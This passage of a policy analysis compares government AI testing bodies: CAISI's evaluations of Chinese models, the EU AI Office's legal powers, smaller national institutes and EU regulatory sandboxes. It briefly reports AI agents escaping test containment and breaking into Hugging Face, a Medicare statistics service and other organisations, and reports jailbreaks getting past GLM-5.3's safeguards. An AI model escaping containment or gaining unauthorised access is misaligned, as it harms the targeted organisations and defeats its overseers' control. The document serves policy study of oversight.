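Lutnick's conclusion that "American AI dominates" fits the measurements reasonably well, but his claim that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted" is a political judgement. Readers abroad find it harder to trust the center as a neutral tester when a minister announces such a judgement alongside the results.

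The later evaluations are better evidence that the staff report what they find. In 2025 the center found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI (the center's name at the time) found the Chinese model cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

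The same evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. To get this figure, the center used item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The center then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The center then looked for the date when American models had been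 at DeepSeek's level.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. The center chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which protects against picking the ones that made the Chinese model look bad, and some of them are not public. Its assessment of another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, shows where the differences are. All scores are percentages.

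| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | not given | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 (partly estimated) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
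| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on the science questions but fall far behind on PortBench and the hacking tests, so the eight months are an average over quite different abilities. Training on public questions may explain part of this pattern. But the hacking tests in the table are public too, and a test can't show much difference between models when they all score above 90%.

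CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The four-month lag matches the one the British AI Security Institute measured on its own short cyber tasks.

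The findings on security were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and the model resisted automated attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than closed American ones. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without stating such a purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The center points out that these results are a lower limit on the danger, since its testers did not remove the model's safeguards as an attacker could.

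In comparing safeguards, the center tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run around them and the Chinese models without any, because a person who downloads a Chinese model would normally use it that way. The results therefore show how the products behave in normal use, but they are weaker evidence of which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

Open-weight models kept improving over the summer. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 32% on ExploitBench in a later evaluation by CAISI, 1.5 times GLM-5.2's score. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. On 17 September the center published its assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model so far on cyber tasks. Barry's report for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind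 on cyber*, reached a similar ranking and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison. Weak safeguards can also help defenders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after American models refused to help.

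GLM-5.3 also exposes a gap in the American system. The framework under Executive Order 14409 gives officials time to prepare only if a developer offers them its model early, and a Chinese company has little reason to do so. The center can test such a model once it is public, but by then attackers have it too. Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models, which would depart considerably from its preference for voluntary measures.

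## The case for a tester with legal powers: the European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can require a developer to open its model for testing. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can fine a developer that refuses and can have a dangerous model taken off the market. Supporters of these powers argue that testing protects the public only if the tester can demand access and act on what it finds. A developer that knows of a serious weakness in its model has the most to lose from letting testers in, so a tester who works by invitation may miss the most serious cases. Without legal powers, the tester also can't stop a developer from ignoring its warnings.

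The EU had no right to access Anthropic's Mythos model when the company announced it in April 2026. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the company did so voluntarily. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

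The law also binds companies that would never volunteer. A Chinese developer that offers a powerful model in the EU has the same duties as an American one, even if it gives the weights away. But the law has little power over a company that keeps its model out of the EU, and a recall cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Which models the rules cover

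The AI Act has one set of rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", the potential to cause serious harm across the EU. Models are classified mainly by how much computing went into training them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the law presumes systemic risk.

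Engineers usually estimate training compute, C, with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take slightly more than the threshold.

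Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it lacks such abilities. The developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Office can find out about a model that is still in training.

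A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork. It also means that someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model does not become a provider, because doing so takes very little computing.

### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data used to train the model. Most must also document how they built the model and help firms that build products on it, although providers of open-source models can be exempt from these two duties.

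Developers of open-source models with systemic risk have the same further duties as other developers at that level. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires them to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The developer therefore does most of the testing, and the Office checks whether the developer has done enough.

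The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific measures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

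The code is meant to fill a gap until Europe has harmonised standards, which are official technical standards that give a company that follows them a legal presumption of compliance. Following the code helps a developer's case but gives no such presumption. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

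### The powers, from questions to fines

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's first choice, with the legal powers in reserve for cases where talks are not enough. Day to day, then, the Office works much as the British institute does, except that both sides know it can turn to those powers if talks fail.

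The mildest power is a formal request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask for the documents a developer must keep and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* (also in the Future of Life Institute's edition) if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint independent experts to run the tests.

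Article 92 itself mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed rules that go much further, allowing the Commission to demand the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Testers may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

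*Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding and so close the matter. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission skip some of these steps and issue interim orders on preliminary evidence of an infringement, including an order that keeps a model off the market.

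None of this amounts to a licence. A developer does not need the Office's approval to release a model.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. The same maximum applies to refusing information or access to a model as to breaking the safety rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusal, but this does not appear in Article 101. If the maximum for refusal were lower, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse.

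Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The Office, its panel and its outside experts

The AI Office has six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit deal most directly with the Act. Other units promote robotics, innovation and the use of AI in health, so the office both encourages the industry and polices it. The page lists more than 125 staff. Virkkunen more recently gave a figure of over 140, including more than 40 in the safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

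The Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, among the members and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The panel advises on how to evaluate and classify models. Its most important power is to issue formal alerts, which can lead the Office to evaluate a model or designate it as a systemic risk.

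When the Office wants outside evaluators, it can appoint panel members directly, choose from a standing list, or buy the service through public procurement. The regulation requires it to consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the candidate has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies a candidate. Developers may object to an appointment but cannot veto it. The independence check could be awkward in practice, because few organisations can test frontier models and those with the most experience have often gained it by working for developers.

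### The first test case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had been running AI agents in test environments meant to contain them.

The Office made its first formal requests soon after it gained its powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the developers, but said that some others had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

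On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. If that account is right, it supports the case for legal powers, because voluntary cooperation had not produced enough information. The Commission's questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. The scientific panel had held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

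*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be the formal step towards a possible fine, but the Office can demand access to a model before then.

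### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that this puts them beyond the Commission's reach. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but that hardly describes a commercial product. Lawmakers included these exclusions to protect scientific freedom and avoid hindering product development, according to the recital (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute).

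The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The two articles may be compatible, because a company that sells a model might have to answer for risks that arose while building it, even though the law does not regulate the research itself. On that reading, the Commission could examine how a developer contained a model that it later released, but would have no authority over a model that was never released.

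The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model a company uses purely for its own internal processes can fall outside the rules, unless it has systemic risk. A developer whose own engineers use a frontier model may therefore have placed it on the market in the legal sense before any customer can buy it. The exemption would then no longer cover later tests of that model.

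The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This ground for denying the exemption looks weaker because neither developer had planned a real-world trial, although an agent that breaks into a real company has certainly left the laboratory. Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which models escaped and whether the companies were already selling them or using them in their own work.

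Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. If it adopted the broad reading of the exemption, the Office could do little about accidents in a developer's laboratory until the model was on the market. That would be a serious limit, because some of the most dangerous tests take place before release. In July 2026, Virkkunen argued in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that "testing models before they are released is key to reducing risk".

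### Whether the Office has enough experts

After Anthropic announced Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Christoph thinks the Office is "significantly underresourced". He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit in June 2026. Britain's institute, which has no law to enforce, already has more than 100 technical staff.

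The Office's workload is also growing. Christoph warned in May that amendments then under negotiation would make the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms. The final amendments also allow the Office to run a regulatory sandbox.

Virkkunen told Müller that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds and that ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity work. In July she announced a call for proposals to expand the EU's capacity for evaluating AI, especially in cybersecurity. The added capacity should be operational by 2027. The panel and outside evaluators can fill some of the gap sooner, though most panel members work in universities and cannot replace full-time staff.

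A better reply is that the Act makes developers do the routine testing, so the Office needs enough skill to recognise a poor evaluation but does not have to repeat every good one. That still takes considerable expertise, because an official who has never run such tests could easily judge a model harmless when the developer had done too little to elicit its dangerous capabilities.

A small office can also concentrate on a few prominent cases. The Commission did so with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, it opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, and later against others. Christoph notes that these early cases brought no fines in the first year, but that platforms began to take the rules more seriously. He adds that the team handling the cases was larger than the AI Office's and had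 years of experience in competition law.

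## The case for standards, coordination and local research: the smaller institutes

The British, American and European bodies set out to examine frontier models. Most governments could not do so on the same scale, and few have a company that builds such models. Their hospitals, schools and ministries still use AI, mostly built on models from the United States or China. Supporters of small institutes argue that such a country gains most from work that no foreign body will do for it. Its institute can write guidance for local firms, coordinate ministries' work, fund research, and test models in the country's own languages and for its own uses.

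A developer in California may test its model's refusals of dangerous requests thoroughly in English but hardly at all in Tamil. The blog hey.paris suggests that Australia's institute should test how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. Testers can do this through ordinary accounts on released models, without special access, and the work costs far less than building a cyber range.

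The argument for coordination is that existing regulators need a shared source of expertise. Medicines, workplaces, consumer contracts and online safety each have a regulator, but a medicines regulator may employ nobody who can test an AI model. Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, made this case in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech of July 2026. Regulators would draw on the institute's expertise to apply existing laws, which the government would strengthen where necessary. Charlton called the result "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors".

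### Seven institutes compared

| Country | Host and legal form | Founded | Budget | Staff | Main tasks | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Joint body of ministries, with a secretariat in a public IT agency | February 2024 | ¥380 million (supplementary budget, fiscal 2024) | 31, including people with other posts | Guides to testing, coordination | None |
| Singapore | Centre at Nanyang Technological University | 2022; institute since May 2024 | S$10 million a year | Not given | Test methods, safe model design, tracing AI-made content | None, but it works with a regulator |
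| South Korea | Unit of a state-funded research institute | November 2024 | 10 to 20 billion won a year (2024 plan) | At least 30 (2024 plan) | Evaluation, research | None |
| Canada | Part of the federal industry department | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Not given | Research, partly through outside scientists | None |
| France | Joint body of existing state agencies | January 2025 | Not given | Not given | Evaluation, security research | None |
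| India | Hub under the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission, with universities and others as spokes | Announced January 2025 | Possibly ₹200 million at first | Not given | Standards, identifying risks, research on Indian data | None |
| Australia | Branch of the federal industry department | Announced November 2025, at work since mid-2026 | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Four teams | Testing, advice to regulators, international work | None; the government plans a new AI regulator |

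The South Korean figures were only plans when officials gave them in 2024, and the sum for India is what its institute might draw from a larger programme. France's institute brings together agencies such as the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory, under the economy ministry and the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. France did not create a new legal entity for it. Canada's institute works with CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists at universities.

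Government AI safety institutes have small budgets. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, puts Britain's allocation to its institute in the 2025 spending review at about A$460 million, roughly 16 times Australia's four-year budget for its own. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year, about 50% more than Australia. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, far more than even Britain's allocation.

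### Four ways to build an institute

Japan's institute belongs to no single ministry. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related bodies take part, according to AISI Japan's own overview of its work, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026). The secretariat does the daily work from inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. It studies evaluation methods, drafts standards for the government, collects information on research from companies and universities, and deals with institutes abroad. Ministries should find a guide easier to apply in their own fields if they helped shape it.

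The institute has published a guide to what an AI evaluation should cover and another on red-teaming, and it leads the Network's work on joint testing. But it has few people of its own. Some of its 31 staff also work for the host agency or for the research institute RIKEN, and Japan's Cabinet Office lists the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, as a current executive of the insurance group Sompo.

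Japanese officials no longer think this is enough. In its plan to strengthen the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), METI admits that weak staffing and funding have left the institute unable to do its job properly. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* describes a draft national plan from December 2025 to double the staff "immediately". The prime minister wants to increase it further to about 200, close to the size of the British institute, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The institute would still issue no fines or approvals, but the government, which began with guidance and coordination, has concluded that it also needs many more people who can test models.

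Singapore gave the work of an AI safety institute to an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which opened in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million. Its partner is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media and also runs a sandbox for AI products. This division of labour is sensible because academics develop the tests, and an authority that deals with companies every day can get firms to use them.

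*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, found that Singapore's institute, which was converted from an existing body, had already red-teamed a frontier model when most institutes were still hiring. It is unclear whether the institute's S$10 million a year is new money. The original grant would provide the same amount if spread over five years, and if that is the source, the money will run out in 2027.

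South Korea placed its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. The host already has engineers, offices and payroll staff, so the new unit can begin with research. Its planned budget is roughly $7 million to $14 million a year, about as much as the American center receives. A possible drawback is that the host mainly develops new technology, so the institute's staff look for faults in AI while working for an organisation that wants it to succeed. The institute has a firmer legal basis than most because South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it.

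India's institute has a hub-and-spoke design, with the hub in the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Universities, companies and other partners are the spokes and carry out the projects. Before deciding on this design, the ministry consulted Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Indian Institutes of Technology and digital rights groups, among others, in October 2024. It then moved the institute's purpose away from regulation and towards setting standards and identifying risks.

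The institute is meant to use Indian datasets and reflect the country's many languages and cultures. Spreading the work across partner institutions helps with this, since no single laboratory could have speakers of every major Indian language. It also makes a small budget go further, because the partners already have staff and equipment. But ₹200 million is only a little over $2 million, and divided among many partners it would pay for a few modest projects each.

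### What Australia's institute has done

Australia's institute is the newest of the seven. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a brief to ministers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes four teams. One watches for new risks and harms, one tests models, one advises agencies and regulators, and one tracks whether those regulators act on the advice. The institute "has no statutory powers" and does not advise the public. The National AI Centre, another government body, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

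Officials expected the institute to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. On 25 May, when Australia announced an agreement with Britain to share expertise and testing practices, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established". Australia reached a similar agreement with Canada the same month. In a mid-July speech, Charlton said the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners "in its first month of operations", but named no models and gave no results.

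Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, leads Australia's AI Safety Institute. Its staff include people who have worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. It lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency, among its technical partners. It has also contributed to the Network's joint tests, including one on how models perform in different languages.

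Two research projects were under way in July. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what happens when many AI agents deal with one another. One firm's agent might pass an error or a malicious instruction to a supplier's agent, which then passes it on. Every firm may have tested its own agent properly, but none can see the whole chain. CSIRO leads the other project, with British support, on how people can check the behaviour of AI systems more capable than today's. Both look like good choices for a small institute because neither depends on early access to new models.

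Events soon tested Charlton's argument for relying on existing regulators. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government service that publishes Medicare statistics. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that OpenAI cooperated well after disclosing the incident, but had disclosed it too slowly and in the wrong way. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory incident reporting with fixed deadlines.

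On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The planned duties include risk assessments, security controls and evaluation of models by outsiders (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government had evidently decided that the existing regulators were not enough for frontier developers. It may now need the institute more, because a regulator needs someone who can judge the quality of the evaluations it receives from developers.

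### Kenya and the proposals for an African institute

Kenya is the only African member of the Network, but it has no institute. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the Network's launch in November 2024. Membership gives Kenya a voice in discussions about how to test models, though it has no laboratory to run the tests.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent. The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as false information meant to sway public opinion. It would also represent African priorities abroad. The paper's idea of safety is wider than that of the British or American bodies and includes lost jobs, environmental damage and human rights.

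They also want benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. These would support an early-warning system for deepfakes and inflammatory stories spreading in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo, which existing safety research has largely ignored. Local knowledge matters a great deal because a tester who does not know the politics behind a phrase may not recognise it as incitement.

The proposed institute would face practical obstacles. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its researchers struggle to run large automated evaluations, and the institute would have to find a source of computing power. Government interest has also been limited. Segun and colleagues cite an index that recorded activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, though its data end in November 2023. The proposal does not name a host country or say how much the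 institute would cost.

### China's counterpart

China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025. The association links existing universities and research bodies, which still do the testing, and mainly represents them in exchanges with institutes abroad. Its structure resembles India's hub and spokes, but it puts more weight on diplomacy. Because China does not belong to the Network, these exchanges are one of the few ways Chinese researchers can compare methods with Western testers.

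The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, also does this kind of work. Its head, Zeng Yi, co-led an international assessment with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had made good progress setting up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

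### Duplication, access and specialisation

That finding supports a common objection to small institutes. Founding one is easier than staffing it with people who can test a model, and a dozen governments may write much the same guide to red-teaming. If each also repeats the British institute's cyber tests with a fraction of its money, the results will add little. Repeating a test independently can catch mistakes, but only if the second team is about as skilled as the first.

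Access to models before release is the harder problem. hey.paris points out that a country which imports its models will usually test them after their worldwide release, which is "less prevention than documentation". Developers also have little reason to deal with a dozen testers before a launch. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen the British institute because it did the best work.

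Agreements with developers help somewhat. Japan's institute signed one with Anthropic in October 2025. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, it mainly covers sharing evaluation practices, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's description doesn't mention unreleased models. Anthropic mentions "early access", but it is describing its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes together, so Japan may have had much less of it than the others. The company has promised Australia that it will share findings about its models' abilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. These findings are useful, but they are the developer's account of its own product.

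The usual advice to a small institute is to specialise. hey.paris argues that Australia needs a niche, such as particular risks or methods suited to countries that import AI. Testing models only after their release is then less of a problem. If a released model gives bad medical advice in Tamil, the developer can correct the error in the next update, and a health ministry can decline to buy the model in the meantime. The institute also does not have to build everything itself, since the British institute's Inspect software is free.

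A country that specialises depends on others to test for the most dangerous capabilities. Australia's agreement with Britain gives it shared methods and expertise, but Britain's access depends on the goodwill of American companies and, as the 17 days without early access in autumn 2026 showed, on the White House. A partner that relied on British results would have had to wait as well.

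## Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

A country that leaves frontier testing to others must still decide whether its own firms' products are safe and lawful. The EU AI Act makes this difficult for both firms and regulators. A firm that sells a high-risk AI system, such as software that decides who gets a loan, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and ensure a human can oversee it. Most of these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so a firm cannot yet look up how an authority judged a similar product.

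Supporters of sandboxes believe that regulators and firms learn best by working through a product together before it goes on sale. The firm finds out what the law requires of its product, and the regulator finds out which rules are unclear or do not fit. Justo Hidalgo, head of AI at the Spanish industry association Adigital, argues in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* (2026) that a common European system of sandboxes would make supervision a way for institutions to learn, without relaxing the rules.

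*AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) says that consumers should also benefit from safer products. But it cites a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that extra paperwork and a shortage of resources can outweigh the benefits. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) describes three challenges for governments: building enough expertise, coordinating the authorities involved, and making the scheme attractive to firms.

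Attracting firms to a sandbox may be harder in AI than in finance, where a sandbox can let a firm trade temporarily without a licence. Most AI products need no licence, because the firm checks its own product and declares that it complies. A sandbox under the AI Act therefore mainly offers advice.

### From application to exit report

A start-up with software that scores loan applicants, for example, can apply to the national authority that runs the sandbox. Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires the authority to admit firms by fair and transparent criteria and to answer within three months. Small firms normally take part free of charge.

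The Act leaves the detailed selection criteria and procedures to an implementing act, a set of common rules adopted by the Commission. Commission staff published a draft in December 2025, and the Commission invited comments until 13 January 2026. The draft gives small firms priority and lets authorities recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The European Data Protection Supervisor issued formal comments on 6 March (EDPS, 2026). In April the European Parliamentary Research Service noted that the Commission had not yet adopted the implementing act. In July lawmakers widened the implementing act's scope to include how sandboxes are governed and how data protection authorities take part. Without common rules, countries could set very different entry conditions, and firms could look for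 the most lenient authority.

Once the authority admits the start-up, the two agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the trial's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. For the loan software, the plan might require the firm to run 5,000 past applications through the system and compare the scores of men and women with similar incomes and debts. The firm has a strong reason to negotiate the plan carefully, because its protection from fines depends on following it.

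The firm can then develop, train and test its system. A sandbox may be physical, digital or both, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. It may also include a trial with real customers. The authority advises the firm on its legal duties and helps it identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Because loan applications contain personal data, the data protection authority must also take part.

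The Act sets no fixed length for a trial. In 73 financial sandboxes that the World Bank studied, testing periods ranged from three months to two years, and more than two-thirds lasted at least a year. A start-up that has to raise money every year or so may find a trial of that length slow.

The authority keeps its ordinary powers during the trial. If the software gives lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group, the firm must correct the problem. If no effective correction is possible, the authority can suspend or end the trial, and must inform the AI Office if it does. The law also requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, so the same officials may have to encourage a project and decide whether to stop it.

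At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, what the tests found and what both sides learned. On request, it also gives the firm written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The firm can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before sale. Assessors must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which reproduces the amended article.

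The report is useful, but it is much weaker than a certificate and does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess themselves, so there is often no outside assessor whose work the report could shorten. It is more useful when the law requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to certify products, or when an authority questions the product after its release.

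Other firms and regulators also learn less from the exit report than the idea of shared learning suggests. The Commission and the AI Board may read it only if the firm agrees, and it may be published only if both the firm and the authority explicitly agree. National authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned, but the law allows them to publish only an abstract. A firm can therefore keep most of the details of a failed test private, even if others could learn from them.

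In a 2026 policy note, CybeRights concludes that sandboxes will achieve their aims only if authorities design them for learning. For the loan software, that could mean agreeing at the start which results the authority may share, because the firm has little reason to agree once a test has gone badly.

### Fines, liability and personal data

Authorities may not fine a firm participating in a sandbox for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the conditions of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. They also may not fine the firm under another law if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance.

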